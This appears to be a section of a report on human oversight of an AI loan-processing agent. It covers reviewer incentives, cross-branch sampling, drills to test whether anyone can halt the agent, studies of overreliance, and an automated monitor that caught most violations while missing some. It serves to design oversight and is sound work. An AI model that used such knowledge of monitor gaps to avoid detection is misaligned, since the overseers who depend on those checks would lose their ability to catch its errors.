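Whoever reviews the agent's work should not gain when it is approved. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation, and it follows from Sterz and colleagues' requirement that overseers have fitting intentions. A salesperson who earns commission on each loan, for instance, should not be the reviewer. Ana has a subtler version of this problem, because she gets through her queue faster if she signs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of overseers who have a throughput target. It also recommends telling overseers plainly that they may override the system, and including cases known to be wrong in their training.

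The argument for separation is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on experiments. One drawback of separation is that outsiders know less about the files. Two branches could reduce this problem by reviewing samples of each other's files, since officers at another branch understand lending but don't share this office's targets. Those officers would need the authority to halt the agent, and the lender would have to check that the branches weren't being too lenient with each other. If nobody has halted the agent for a year, the lender should run a drill to test whether anyone is able to halt it.

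### Whether the effort is necessary

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The distinction is fair, but some of their evidence of mental decline comes from self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is very different from work in a loan office.

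Contrary to another objection, better explanations and logs will not be enough. These tools help, but no interface can cure a tired reviewer or remove a bad target. Research on explanations supports this view. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those people have stopped judging carefully. The reply seems right for now, but it doesn't show that people must check individual decisions.

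### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Vaccaro and colleagues' averages suggest that a human check can make decisions worse. Xu and colleagues found that an AI model alone answered 68.9% of their questions correctly, and that letting people answer the ones where the AI was less confident raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones those were. A lender that sends officers only the files the agent is unsure about could therefore miss files where an officer would have caught a mistake, and Carmen's might well not have been sent.

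In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had more success using the AI's confidence to divide the work in a fact-checking experiment. The best arrangement let the AI settle the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. With GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment, this arrangement beat full automation. Agarwal et al. estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the advantage would be negligible.

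Lending differs from checking facts because Ana can find out things that the agent doesn't know. Without that difference, the lender could reasonably remove her from most decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, whereas giving them contextual information did. Ana is likely to add more by phoning Carmen than by rereading the draft. Someone also needs the power to stop the agent, even if it is usually right.

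Automated checks work better when no judgement is needed, such as for comparing dates, adding up income or blocking any refusal that mentions a career break. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automated monitor that could block an agent's actions cut harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. It detected 89.2% of violations, and a person relying on it would probably never hear about the rest. A second AI model can also help if it isn't a copy of the first.

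It is better to narrow the agent's task when the overseer can't get the information, time or authority to judge the work. If the lender won't pay for phone calls, an officer should assess applicants with career breaks from scratch, and the agent should only gather their documents.

### The lending office, redesigned

Suppose 60 of the day's 200 files involve a possible refusal or an unusual history. At 12 minutes each, they take 720 of the officers' 960 minutes. Ana and Ben also check 14 approvals from another branch at 10 minutes each, assess one file each without the agent (25 minutes per file), and handle one planted file. That leaves 38 minutes for objections and changes to the rules. Carmen's file is now one of the 60. The agent flags the two missing years, and Ben phones to ask about them before anyone decides.

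The drawback is that 126 approvals a day go out unread. The other branch checks 14 of this office's approvals a day, or 280 a month. Even if it found no errors in a month, about 1% of approvals could still be wrong, which would be roughly one bad loan a day.

| Choice | New arrangement | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The manager sets written limits, and either officer can suspend verdicts on a class of applicants | Objections wait for weeks |
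| What officers review | Facts and flags on 60 files, plus 14 sampled approvals | The same error keeps appearing in samples |
| How often | About 40 files per officer instead of 100, riskiest first | Officers catch fewer planted errors in the afternoon |
| Active judgement | Own verdict first, one planted error a day, one unaided file each | Officers nearly always switch to the agent's verdict |
| Who oversees | Officers with no quota, and another branch that can halt the agent | Nobody can remember how to halt it |
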